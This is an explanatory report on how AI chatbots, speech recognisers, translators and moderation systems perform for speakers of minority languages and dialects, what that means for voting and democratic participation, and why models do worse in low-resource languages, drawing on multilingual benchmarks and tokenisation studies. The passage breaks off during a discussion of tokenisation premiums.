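# How AI systems serve speakers of minority languages and dialects, and what this means for democratic participation

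## Who is affected, and how does language bear on taking part in politics?

Citizens and governments now communicate partly through artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions, transcribe speech, translate documents and filter posts. Most of these systems work best in the standard forms of English and a few other widely written languages. People who use other languages or dialects may therefore get worse information about elections and find it harder to make themselves heard between elections.

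A US citizen in Minnesota might ask a chatbot, in Spanish, whether she can vote by mail. The chatbot might accurately confirm that she can and explain how to apply for a ballot, but leave out the date by which the election office must receive her completed ballot. If she mails it too late, her vote will not count. This kind of failure is common. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit of six chatbots in ten states, rated only 42 percent of the Spanish answers to this question complete and accurate, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. An answer that is basically correct but lacks a step, deadline or exception the voter needs is an omission. Omissions are hard to catch because the reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

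### Languages, dialects and accents

A minority language is one that fewer people speak than the country's dominant language, even if it is widely spoken elsewhere. Welsh in Britain is an example. The US government uses a separate term, limited English proficiency, for people who speak English less than "very well". In 2013, Spanish speakers made up 64 percent of this population, Chinese speakers 6 percent, Vietnamese speakers 3 percent, and speakers of Korean and Tagalog 2 percent each, according to the law professor Spencer Overton's *Overcoming Racial Harms to Democracy from Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

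A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training software, however many people speak it. Spanish is a minority language in the United States, but it is among the languages with the most data. Researchers call Quechua and Amharic low-resource, although Quechua has millions of speakers in South America, and Amharic has about 22 million in Ethiopia and is a working language of the country's federal government.

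Speakers of minority dialects have a different problem, because developers may have plenty of data for their language but little for their dialect. The most common example in US research is African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Regional forms of Arabic raise the same difficulty. An accent involves only pronunciation, so it matters when someone talks into a phone but not when they type to a chatbot.

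Many people belong to more than one of these groups. A Hmong-speaking citizen in Minnesota uses a minority language that, according to Overton, may be entirely missing from developers' training data, and she may also speak English with an accent. Distinguishing the groups is still useful because they need different remedies. More Hmong text would not help a Black Texan whose voicemail a speech recogniser has transcribed incorrectly.

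### Ranking languages by their data

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual measure of how much data a language has. It sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes, from 0 (poorest) to 5 (richest), based on their labelled and unlabelled data. Labelled data is material that people have annotated for a task, such as questions paired with correct answers, and the paper measures it by the number of datasets for each language in two large research catalogues. Unlabelled data is plain text, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages. Each dataset counts as one unit regardless of its size, because tasks need such different amounts of data. At the time, a competitive translation system took millions of examples and a question-answering system around 100,000.

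| Class | Joshi and colleagues' name | What exists | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually nothing | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | Navajo, Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | Zulu, Irish, Amharic | 19 | 300 million |
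| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Much plain text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | Dominant online, with heavy investment | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The table shows that the amount of data available for a language is only loosely related to its number of speakers. Hungarian, for example, is in class 4 although it has fewer speakers than Amharic. The minority languages of the United States range from Navajo in class 1 to Spanish in class 5.

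The classes are crude, though. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) lists Slovene, an official language of the European Union, as an example of class 0, which is hard to believe of a national language with its own schools and press. Languages in the same class can also have little in common besides their data. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, pairs two from class 1: Cherokee, an endangered language with around 2,000 speakers, and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, with about 50,000. The review also found that researchers call languages low-resource for different reasons, including political neglect, a shortage of trained linguists, missing software and a community's lack of say over what developers build.

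Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, found that 1,073 languages have been called "low-resource" or something similar, with anywhere from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. They propose a score from 0 to 100 instead. It combines a language's presence in text collections, language models, benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions used to compare models) and translated text with the number of its grammars and dictionaries. Of 8,168 languages, 73.6 percent score below 10, and more than half of those score zero. The score largely agrees with the old ranking, with the median rising from 7.7 in class 0 to about 95 in the top class. One weakness is that a language earns credit when developers list it as covered, whether or not the model handles it well.

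The language gap is the difference in a system's score when only the language of use changes. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same questions about the same articles in 18 languages and found larger gaps in the lower resource classes. But the gap for Swahili, a class 2 language, was smaller than the gap for Portuguese, which they had chosen as their data-rich comparison. A language's class is therefore a reasonable but rough guess at how well AI will serve its speakers.

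### Four kinds of system

Chatbots run on language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. During training, the model learns to predict words. In Overton's example, it learns that "peanut butter" is likely to fill the blank in "the sandwich contains ____ and jelly". Developers then adjust it with smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions. Without web search, a chatbot's answers depend on what it learned from its training text, which may predate the latest change in election law. Many chatbots therefore use web search, also called retrieval. Software finds pages and passes their contents to the model, which writes an answer from them. Language can affect whether the chatbot searches, which pages it finds and how well the answer is worded. Some developers also build in an election block, which makes the chatbot refuse election questions,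 often with a referral to another source.

Speech recognition turns sound into text. Developers train it on recordings matched with transcripts, so it does best on voices like those in the recordings. The standard measure of its accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, dropped and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If a caller tells an election office "I never got my mail ballot" and the software writes "I ever got my ballot", one word is wrong and one is missing out of six, an error rate of 33 percent. The measure treats all words alike, so dropping "never", which reverses the meaning, raises the error rate by the same amount as dropping "my".

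Machine translation systems are trained largely on parallel text, meaning the same sentences in two languages, and general language models now translate too. Translation quality can depend on the direction. Overton cites reporting from 2023 that AI systems translated well into English but struggled to translate out of it, especially into languages with non-Latin scripts such as Korean. The gap may have narrowed since, but direction matters for civic uses. Voters with limited English need ballots and notices translated out of English, while officials who want to read those voters' letters need translation into English.

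Content moderation is the removal, down-ranking or blocking of posts by a platform's staff or software. The software learns from posts that people have marked as acceptable or unacceptable, then estimates which label fits a new post. Moderation can remove harmless posts or leave harmful ones up, and Overton collects cases of both. Some moderation systems were more likely to flag African American English as offensive, and one platform missed more false claims in Spanish than in English.

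### Where language meets participation

Voters have to learn the rules before they vote, and in the United States these are unusually local. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) notes that registration deadlines, mail-ballot procedures and polling places vary by state, county or precinct. It also cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that people already ask ChatGPT how to register and where to vote in the languages they prefer. However, de la Fuente and colleagues note that only a small proportion of American voters knowingly turn to chatbots for political information, so chatbots are one source among several for now.

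Language also matters when people register and vote, because they have to deal with forms, identity checks and ballots. Section 203 of the US Voting Rights Act requires certain places to provide election materials in listed minority languages. Election offices have also begun to offer automated help. The Arizona Secretary of State's Office offers its 2026 voter chatbot, BallotBot, in English and Spanish, both class 5 languages. Many Arizonans also speak Navajo, a class 1 language.

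People also take part by speaking in public, online or at meetings, where moderation, captions and translation affect who can follow whom. Governments also consult and count people through hearings, written comments and surveys. When software transcribes, sorts or summarises what residents said, a mistake can remove someone's view from the record without their knowledge. This is probably the least visible way language affects participation, since a voter whose ballot is rejected may at least receive a notice.

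Overton's account of what participation is for helps explain why all of these belong together. Participation, of which voting is only one part, lets people compare experiences, find shared problems, form coalitions and press officials to respond. It also gives officials better information and makes their decisions more legitimate.

He ties these functions to multiracial democracy, in which citizens of all racial groups can take part and be represented on equal terms. He adopts the political scientist Steven Levitsky's definition, a democracy "where the rights of individuals of all ethnic groups are protected equally." Language matters here because it is closely linked to race in the United States. People of colour make up a little over 40 percent of the population but, according to 2013 figures, more than 86 percent of people with limited English proficiency.

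Overton then makes the stronger claim that a faulty tool can harm people who never use it. The weight of a vote depends on the other votes cast. If a voice assistant at the polls works better for non-Latino voters than for Latino ones, and the two groups tend to prefer different candidates, then Latinos who voted without trouble also lose influence, because some like-minded voters could not vote. The logic is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how many voters rely on the tool and how many of them it keeps from voting when no poll worker is there to help. Overton does not give those numbers.

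### Does democracy need a shared language?

Overton treats language mainly as a barrier to equal rights. In *Politics in the Vernacular*, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka (2001) argues that its role is more fundamental, because citizens who deliberate together must understand and trust one another. Citizens in working democracies manage this across differences of religion, ideology and race, but differences of language are harder to overcome. In Belgium, Switzerland, Spain and Canada, politics has tended to divide into self-governing language territories, and elites conduct the debate above that level.

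Kymlicka argues that "democratic politics is politics in the vernacular". Most people feel comfortable arguing about politics only in their own language, and debating takes far more fluency than shopping or travelling. Political speech also has ritual elements that a competent foreign speaker may miss. He concludes that the more debate takes place in the vernacular, the more people will join in. He adds that people see a slight to the public standing of their mother tongue as an attack on their identity.

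Kymlicka was defending self-government for national minorities such as the Québécois and the Flemish, and he accepts that states may encourage immigrants to integrate into the national culture. His argument therefore doesn't directly imply that Minnesota owes its Spanish speakers politics in Spanish. But his observation about fluency still applies. A citizen whose English is good enough for work may struggle to follow the text of a ballot measure.

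Archibugi (2005), in *The language of democracy*, replied that democratic politics should imply a willingness to overcome language barriers. He grants that a single language makes democracy easier, but he thinks the vernacular thesis is dangerous as a principle because a majority could use it to exclude or forcibly assimilate people who speak something else. He argues that democracy must, where necessary, be "in Esperanto", meaning that individuals and governments have a duty to remove language barriers, whatever the means. Bonotti and Stojanović (2021) have since defended multilingual democracy against the ideal of one common language.

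Much of the disagreement depends on what people think democracy is. If it is mainly adding up votes, Archibugi observes, translating the options into every needed language does most of what is required. If it is also discussion, translation is needed in local meetings too. Parliaments can hire interpreters, but residents' committees and parent-teacher meetings mostly can't. Cheap machine interpretation could help there, and if it worked equally well in every language, it would weaken the practical side of Kymlicka's case. His remark about ritual would still hold, since a listener can receive an accurate translation of every word and still miss what the speaker is doing with them.

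## How large is the language gap today, and which languages does it still affect?

In late 2026, the strongest AI models score almost as well on standard exams in Spanish, Chinese or Korean as in English. The gap is still wide in languages such as Quechua and Guarani in South America or Fon in Benin, and with small or older models it is wide in many more. The measured gap also depends on the test, because a model can pick the right answer to an exam question in Yoruba and still write poor Yoruba.

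### Exam scores are nearly level

Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives current scores for Claude models on Global-MMLU, which extends MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) to 42 languages. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The page covers 14 languages besides English and gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. A model that answered 90 percent of the questions correctly in English and 81 percent in Hindi would be listed at 90 percent for Hindi.

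The table compares some of these figures with those Anthropic published in 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 is the company's strongest public model, and Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small, cheap one. Opus 4 was the strongest model in the 2025 table and Haiku 3.5 was the weakest.

| Language | Fable 5.2 (2026) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Opus 4 (2025) | Haiku 3.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 94.6% |
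| Chinese | 99.6% | 97.7% | 96.7% | 90.9% |
| Korean | 99.6% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 89.1% |
| Arabic | 99.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 72.9% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% | 89.5% | 64.7% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% | 78.9% | 46.1% |

The small model of 2026 roughly matches the best model of 2025 in most of these languages and clearly beats it in Swahili and Yoruba. The comparison is only rough because Anthropic changed both the test and the settings. In 2025 it used MMLU questions professionally translated into 14 languages, a different set from Global-MMLU. It now runs the models at their highest reasoning effort and leaves out questions that safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, which make up at most 1.7 percent of the questions behind any score. For Fable 5.2 in Yoruba, the gap is about as large as that percentage.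 Haiku's rise in Yoruba from 46 to 87 percent is probably too large to come from the changes in method alone.

Multiple-choice scores also overstate the ability of weak models. Guessing among four options gets about a quarter of the questions right, so a model that scored 80 percent in English and guessed at random in Yoruba would still reach 31 percent of its English score. The 46 percent that Haiku 3.5 reached on this scale in 2025 was not far above guessing.

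### What happens when a model has to write

Multiple-choice tests require a model to read a language but not to write it. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that the usual multilingual tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each with and without a reasoning step. The six versions ranked almost the same on a translated maths competition as on an English one, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their scores on the translated competition had almost no relation (−0.09) to their user ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Scores on INCLUDE, an exam-style test built on regional knowledge, had a correlation of 0.83 with scores on an English knowledge test and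 −0.26 with the user ratings.

This objection applies less to Anthropic's figures, since dividing by the model's own English score cancels out much of the effect of subject knowledge. But those figures still measure only how well the model reads, and a Yoruba speaker who asks a chatbot how to register to vote also needs the reply to make sense in Yoruba.

Round-trip translation tests how well a model writes in a given language. The model translates an English text into that language and back, and a judge compares the two English versions. If the meaning has changed, at least one of the translations contains an error. The test requires no correct translation for comparison, and the judge needs to know only English, so it is useful for languages where fluent graders are hard to find.

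Skorobogat and colleagues made the test harder by translating 200 texts through chains of four languages and then back into English. The African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Another language model then deducts 1 point for an awkward phrase, 5 for a real change of meaning and 25 for a complete loss of meaning or a dangerous error. A text passes if it scores at least 80.

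Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 97.0 percent of the time on the chains of well-resourced languages in East Asia, Central Europe and the Near East, but averaged 59.2 percent on the African and South American chains. The next best model on those two chains, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, averaged 32.0 percent, and 13 of the 22 model versions passed less than 3 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash passed 78.5 percent of the time on the African chain and 40.0 percent on the South American one, while Gemma 4 31B passed 60.0 percent and 4.0 percent.

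Part of this collapse occurs because each chain contains five translations. If every step independently kept a text intact nine times out of ten, only 59 percent of texts would remain intact after all five. Gemini's average is also 59 percent, so its results are compatible with fairly good single translations, but chaining alone can't explain the scores near zero. The chained scores also don't show which language caused the errors. Round-trip scores agreed closely with LMArena ratings (a correlation of 0.94), but that comparison covered six model versions and seven well-resourced languages, so it gives little direct support for the scores in Quechua.

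In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) removed the chain by translating the same 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and directly back, which makes scores comparable across languages. The sentences contain things that translation tends to lose, such as irony, idioms, exact quantities and who did what to whom. Three language models from different companies scored each result from 1 to 5. On a sample of 300 results, their average score agreed well with that of three professional linguists (correlation 0.78), and the agreement was no worse for low-resource languages.

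Burkert and colleagues convert the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Across the 53 models they tested, German averaged 0.88 and French 0.87 on the harder sentences, while Fijian averaged 0.29, Quechua 0.30 and Guarani 0.31. On the original five-point scale, German is about 4.5, which means nearly all of the meaning is preserved. Quechua is about 2.2, and the graders' instructions define a 2 as a sentence with a substantial part of its meaning missing or wrong. These averages include both strong and weak models, so they don't show how well the best chatbot performs.

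Another task was to judge whether a sentence contained a grammatical error. On sentences that linguists had chosen to be as hard as possible, the best model scored only 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the typical model was at chance. The same kinds of model scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on ordinary errors. Models accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected good ones. This matters most if an organisation uses a model to check its own translations, because the check is likely to be too lenient.

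### Changing only the language of a document

Translation scores don't measure whether a model can use a document in another language, for instance when a chatbot looks up an official notice in Haitian Creole. Da Silva and Eicher test this by having the same model answer the same questions, always in English, while changing only the language of the article it reads. Their main analysis covers 150 articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, with all translations done by humans.

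The score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer. If the reference is "noon on Friday" and the model writes "on Friday", it scores 0.8 out of 1, because both its words are right but one of the three reference words is missing. A correct answer in different words scores badly, which helps explain why the models averaged 0.456 even in English.

With Portuguese articles, the average score was 0.395, which is 0.061 below the English average of 0.456. For the other 16 languages together, the gap was 0.078, which puts their average at about 0.378, or about 17 percent below English. Da Silva and Eicher warn against reading this drop in the score as 17 percent fewer correct answers.

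Nearly four fifths of that gap was already present in Portuguese, a language with plenty of data. The remaining 0.017 is an average, and the drop was much larger in a few languages. Compared with Portuguese, the models lost a further 0.059 in Ayacucho Quechua, 0.048 in Aymara and 0.043 in Fon.

In a smaller check, Da Silva and Eicher gave four of the models 36 of the questions without any article, and the models averaged 0.285 from general knowledge and guesswork. Adding the article in English raised the average by 0.147, compared with 0.087 in Portuguese and 0.006 in Fon, so the models did about as well without the Fon article as with it.

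The answers lost quality mostly by omitting information. Da Silva and Eicher had two language models label 2,000 pairs of answers, deliberately including many pairs where a loss looked likely. One model labelled 246 answers as correct in English but incomplete in the other language, and only 25 as correct in English but contradicting the reference in the other language. An answer to a voter that left out a deadline would count as incomplete.

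The exact size of this gap is uncertain. All the articles come from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, a rare source of careful translations into small languages but a narrow one in subject and style. A language model wrote the questions behind the headline figure, and questions that people had written for the same articles produced a gap about twice as large, 0.152. The human raters who checked the scoring hardly agreed. Their agreement on whether an answer was adequate was 0.072, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and da Silva and Eicher had wanted at least 0.67.

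The direction of the result is better supported. When raters saw two answers side by side, they preferred the one based on the better-resourced language in 85 of 138 decisive judgments, or 61.6 percent. The languages ranked in much the same order on a second collection of texts, from outside the religious library. All five models showed a gap. The smallest was 0.062, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The largest was 0.101, for Claude Sonnet 5, which also had the highest English score, so a better score in English does not always mean a smaller loss in other languages.

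### Leading models and the rest

Speakers of the same language can get very different service, depending on the model behind the tool they use. Large companies' best models are proprietary, so outsiders can use them only through the company. Open-weight models matter for public services because an office can run a small one cheaply on its own computers.

*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in 12 Southeast Asian languages, using professional translators where a test did not yet exist in a language. On school maths problems, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 percent in English and 96.4 percent across eight low-resource languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 93.2 percent in English to 36.2 percent. Size mattered, as the larger open-weight Gemma 3 27B fell only from 96.0 to 83.6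 percent.

Maths problems may understate the loss because they contain numbers that can be understood in any language. On questions about a passage, even Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in the low-resource group. The comparison is also a little unfair to open-weight models as a class, since the Qwen model dates from 2024 and the Gemini model from 2026. *DEEPSEA* is evidence of a split between new, large models and small, older ones, but it can't separate the effect of openness from those of size and age.

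*HealMed* (2026) reports the same split in medicine, where mistakes can do more harm. The benchmark has 1,000 examples in each of nine languages, and two medical experts fluent in the language reviewed every translation. Of the 14 models tested, the five proprietary ones scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-resourced languages. The gap reached 26.8 points among the open-weight and specialised medical models. None of these got more than 60 percent right in the three lower-resource languages, while the proprietary models got 79 to 84 percent.

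The losses varied across the three languages. Averaged over all 14 models, Thai was 5.9 points below English, about the same as Japanese. Swahili was 15.4 points below and Zulu 28.9, although Joshi and colleagues place both in class 2 of their resource ranking. A model's overall accuracy was also a poor guide to its losses. Two open-weight models each had an overall accuracy of about 65 percent, but one lost 9.7 points in the lower-resource languages and the other lost 26.8.

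*HealMed* also includes questions that require written answers, which partly addresses the complaint about multiple choice. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 out of 5 in the better-resourced languages and 4.35 in the others, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.93 in both. The other eight models scored lower in the less-resourced languages. Across all ten models, the share of answers scoring below 3 rose from 10.3 percent in English to 47.2 percent in Swahili and 59.7 percent in Zulu. Nearly a third of the Zulu answers were partly or wholly in the wrong language. A language model graded the written answers, so these figures are less reliable than the exam scores.

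Small gaps are somewhat unreliable, because the translation of a test affects its results. *HealMed* compared scores on machine-translated questions with scores on versions its experts had corrected, and found an average shift of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, with some scores rising and others falling. The remaining gap for the strongest models is about the same size, so a difference of two or three points between languages may come from the translation as much as from the model.

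*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) compared eight models in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. Their average score fell from 90.7 percent in English to 76.9 in Kazakh and 74.0 in Mongolian, gaps of 13.8 and 16.7 points. The size of the gap varied widely by model. Five models trained mainly on English, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, lost only 4 to 5 points, while two Chinese models lost 12 to 16. Aya Expanse, built specifically for many languages, dropped from 82.3 percent in English to 15.7 in Kazakh and 4.7 in Mongolian. It often failed on Kazakh questions because it replied in Kyrgyz, a related language.

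Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, one of the five models with small losses, is open-weight, which also suggests that openness is not what determines how much a model loses. The study asked only 50 questions per language, so one question is worth 2 points in a model's score. Beibitkhan also reports a "fluency illusion", in which the text still reads well while its content gets worse. The evidence for this is weaker than the term suggests, because fluency in Kazakh fell almost as much as accuracy (11 points versus 13). But fluency started at 100 percent, so a Kazakh reader would still see mostly smooth prose (89 percent) with much less reliable content (65.5 percent).

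These tests cover the main languages of Americans with limited English proficiency fairly well. Anthropic's table includes Spanish, Chinese and Korean, and *DEEPSEA* classes Vietnamese and Filipino (the standard form of Tagalog) as well-resourced. Speakers of these five languages make up most of that population, and the general ability of the best models is no longer the main obstacle for them. Even so, the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues found that Spanish answers about voting by mail were much worse than English ones.

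### Is the gap closing?

Anthropic's two tables suggest that the gap is shrinking, and M-GATE offers better evidence because it tested every model on the same sentences. Burkert and colleagues plotted each model's translation score against its release date. Over the period they cover, the trend rose from 0.82 to 0.85 for nine well-resourced languages and from 0.33 to 0.51 for the low-resource group, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models score about 0.74 in the low-resource group.

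On the graders' five-point scale, the average for low-resource languages rose from about 2.3 to 3.0, and the best models are now near 4. A 3 means the core of the sentence survived but a substantive part, such as a quantity or a condition, was lost or changed. A 4 means a minor loss of detail. This is a large improvement in practice, but a typical model still falls short of what someone would want for a notice about ballot deadlines.

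The trend line compares different models and doesn't follow any one product over time. It includes few models from before 2025, so its starting point is uncertain. Well-resourced languages also had little room left to improve. Burkert and colleagues, who work for the language-services company RWS, keep the test sentences private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents others from rerunning the test. None of these limitations reverses the direction of the result, which fits the rise in Anthropic's figures for Swahili and Yoruba.

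The other studies each measure the gap at a single point in time. *DEEPSEA* and *HealMed* support the claim that leading models are close to parity on many tasks, as does the Kazakh and Mongolian study, though it finds a somewhat larger remaining gap. All three also find that weaker models still have large gaps. The results for long translation chains and for Fon and Quechua show that near parity does not extend to every task or language.

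### Most languages have no test

These results cover only languages that have been tested, a small part of the world's roughly 7,000. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) counted 219 languages, about 3 percent of the total, in 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets. Some 38 percent of the 219 are Indo-European, and many other families have fewer than five languages in the count. The survey calls the coverage "wide but thin" because most repeated and varied testing is in a small core of languages. Tests of safety and toxic content are especially rare, and the survey found only about 25 pairings of a safety dataset with a language, nearly all in better-resourced languages.

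Researchers can cover more languages by using narrower tests. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a machine translation project, has test material in 1,666 languages, nearly a quarter of the world's total. For most of these, the only test text is the Bible. It lacks modern election terms such as "polling place" and "postmark", so a good score gives little idea of how well a system would translate a voter registration form. *ChiKhaPo* (2025) tests whether models can understand and produce single words, and includes languages from every country.

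The tests most relevant to everyday chatbot use still cover far fewer languages. Anthropic's table has 15, da Silva and Eicher's experiment 18, and M-GATE 30. Navajo and Hmong, which many American voters speak, are missing from the first two and from *DEEPSEA* and *HealMed*. These four sources therefore can't show a Hmong speaker in Minnesota whether a chatbot's answers in her language are closer to the Spanish result or the Fon one.

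## Why do models do worse in some languages?

The best-supported reason is that developers have less high-quality text to train on in those languages. Models may also do worse because software splits sentences in those languages into more pieces, developers may correct answers in them less, and models do much of their reasoning in English. The evidence for these other causes is weaker, partly because the same languages tend to be at a disadvantage in all these ways, which makes the causes hard to separate.

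### Collecting the text

A model learns a language from whatever text its developer has gathered, most of it from the web. English made up 89.7 percent of the training data for Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, leaving about a tenth for everything else. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) used the same share of English in its experiments on Southeast Asian languages. The Llama 2 figure is too old to describe the leading models of late 2026, and da Silva and Eicher point out that outsiders can't audit the training text of proprietary models.

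Churchill and Skiena (2026) suggest in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* that widely spoken languages can have little text online because people may prefer to write there in English, even as a second or third language, to reach more readers. They did not test this idea, but it could help explain why software handles Hindi, Bengali and Urdu worse than their numbers of speakers would suggest.

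The evidence that scarcity matters comes mostly from comparing languages. In da Silva and Eicher's article-reading experiment, better-supplied languages tended to have smaller gaps, with a correlation of −0.594 between resource class and language gap. With only 16 languages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14, a weak link, to −0.85, a very strong one. The average gap was 0.104 in class 0, 0.085 in class 1 and between 0.063 and 0.070 in classes 2 to 4. Most of the difference is therefore between the two poorest classes and the rest, and class 0 contained only one language, Fon. Resource class is also only a stand-in for training data, and it may partly reflect past investment in a language's technology.

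### Machine-translated text in small languages

Some of the text that does exist is bad. Wikipedia is sometimes the largest online source for a language with few speakers, so its errors can pass into models trained on it. Volunteers who work on Wikipedia editions in four African languages told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that 40 to 60 percent of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained text produced this way.

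Some of this translation is paid work. Wikipedia editors found that a group called OKA relied mostly on cheap contractors in the Global South and told them to paste articles into popular chatbots, according to 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles*. In a small language such as Inuktitut, this can create a loop in which a model that writes the language poorly produces a faulty article, someone posts it, and the next model trains on it.

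These figures are rough estimates of how much machine text exists, and they don't measure how much worse that text makes a model. They also weaken the resource classes as evidence, because the classes depend partly on counts of Wikipedia pages. Thousands of faulty pages could move a language up the ranking without giving developers anything useful.

### Splitting text into tokens

Before a model processes a sentence, software called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The tokeniser uses a fixed list of tokens, typically 50,000 to 260,000, which the developer creates before training the model.

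Most developers build this list by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbours in a sample of text. Churchill and Skiena illustrate it with "she_shakes_shoes", where the underscore stands for a space. The string has 16 characters. Joining "s" and "h", which occur together three times, leaves 13 tokens. Joining the underscore to "sh" leaves 11, and joining "e" to "s" leaves 9. No pair now occurs twice, so the process stops.

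English and a few other languages supply most of the text used to build a tokeniser, so their common words become single tokens, while words from languages that appear less often in it stay in fragments. In some scripts even one character can take several tokens, because computers store most non-Latin characters as two to four bytes and the tokeniser may need a separate token for each byte.

*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counts the tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and their professional translations. With the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the average sentence takes about 26 tokens in English, 33 in Spanish, 42 in Wolof (a language of Senegal) and 84 in Khmer (the main language of Cambodia). With a tokeniser from the French company Mistral, the average Khmer sentence takes about 387.

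The table gives the number of tokens each language needs for every token of the same content in English.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-5 family) | Google (Gemma 3) | Meta (Llama 3) | Alibaba (Qwen3) | Mistral (Tekken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.26 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
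| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

Serval's company is developing a French tokeniser and so has an interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the counts because these five tokenisers are openly available.

The differences between columns come largely from developers' choices. Alibaba's tokeniser handles Chinese almost as compactly as English but needs more than four times as many tokens for Hindi. Serval tested the cause directly by building tokenisers that differed only in how much French their sample contained. French text took about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the sample had no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of the sample was French. Adding more French helped little and increased the number of tokens needed for English.

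Tokenisers have improved a lot for large languages. Petrov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same content could take up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others, and Ahia and colleagues found that its price varied about tenfold (both cited in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages*, 2026). *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compares old and new tokenisers on the same language, which avoids the distortions of comparing scripts. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) fits 5.5 times as much Hindi into each token as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), but less than 1.1 times as much English.

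Newer tokenisers have narrowed the gap with English, but some smaller languages still need many more tokens. Churchill and Skiena found that Bengali took 9.70 times as many tokens as English with GPT-2's tokeniser and 1.72 times as many with that of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, while Vietnamese fell from 4.60 to 1.50 times. Shan, a language of Myanmar, fell only from 19.09 to 8.10 times, and Amharic still takes 5.91 times as many tokens as English. Official support doesn't guarantee efficient tokenisation either. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) found that TinyAya, an open-weight model that lists Sinhala as a supported language, produces Sinhala sequences 9.1 times as long as those from a tokeniser made for Sinhala alone.

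Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also need many more tokens than English. Breton and Corsican take about twice as many in Serval's counts on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) found that Piedmontese, a regional language of north-western Italy, needed more tokens than the other languages it tested. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Yoruba took 2.37 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokeniser, more than Hindi or Tamil. Yoruba's tone marks and dotted letters may be the reason. The Yoruba text was machine-translated, so the exact figure is uncertain.

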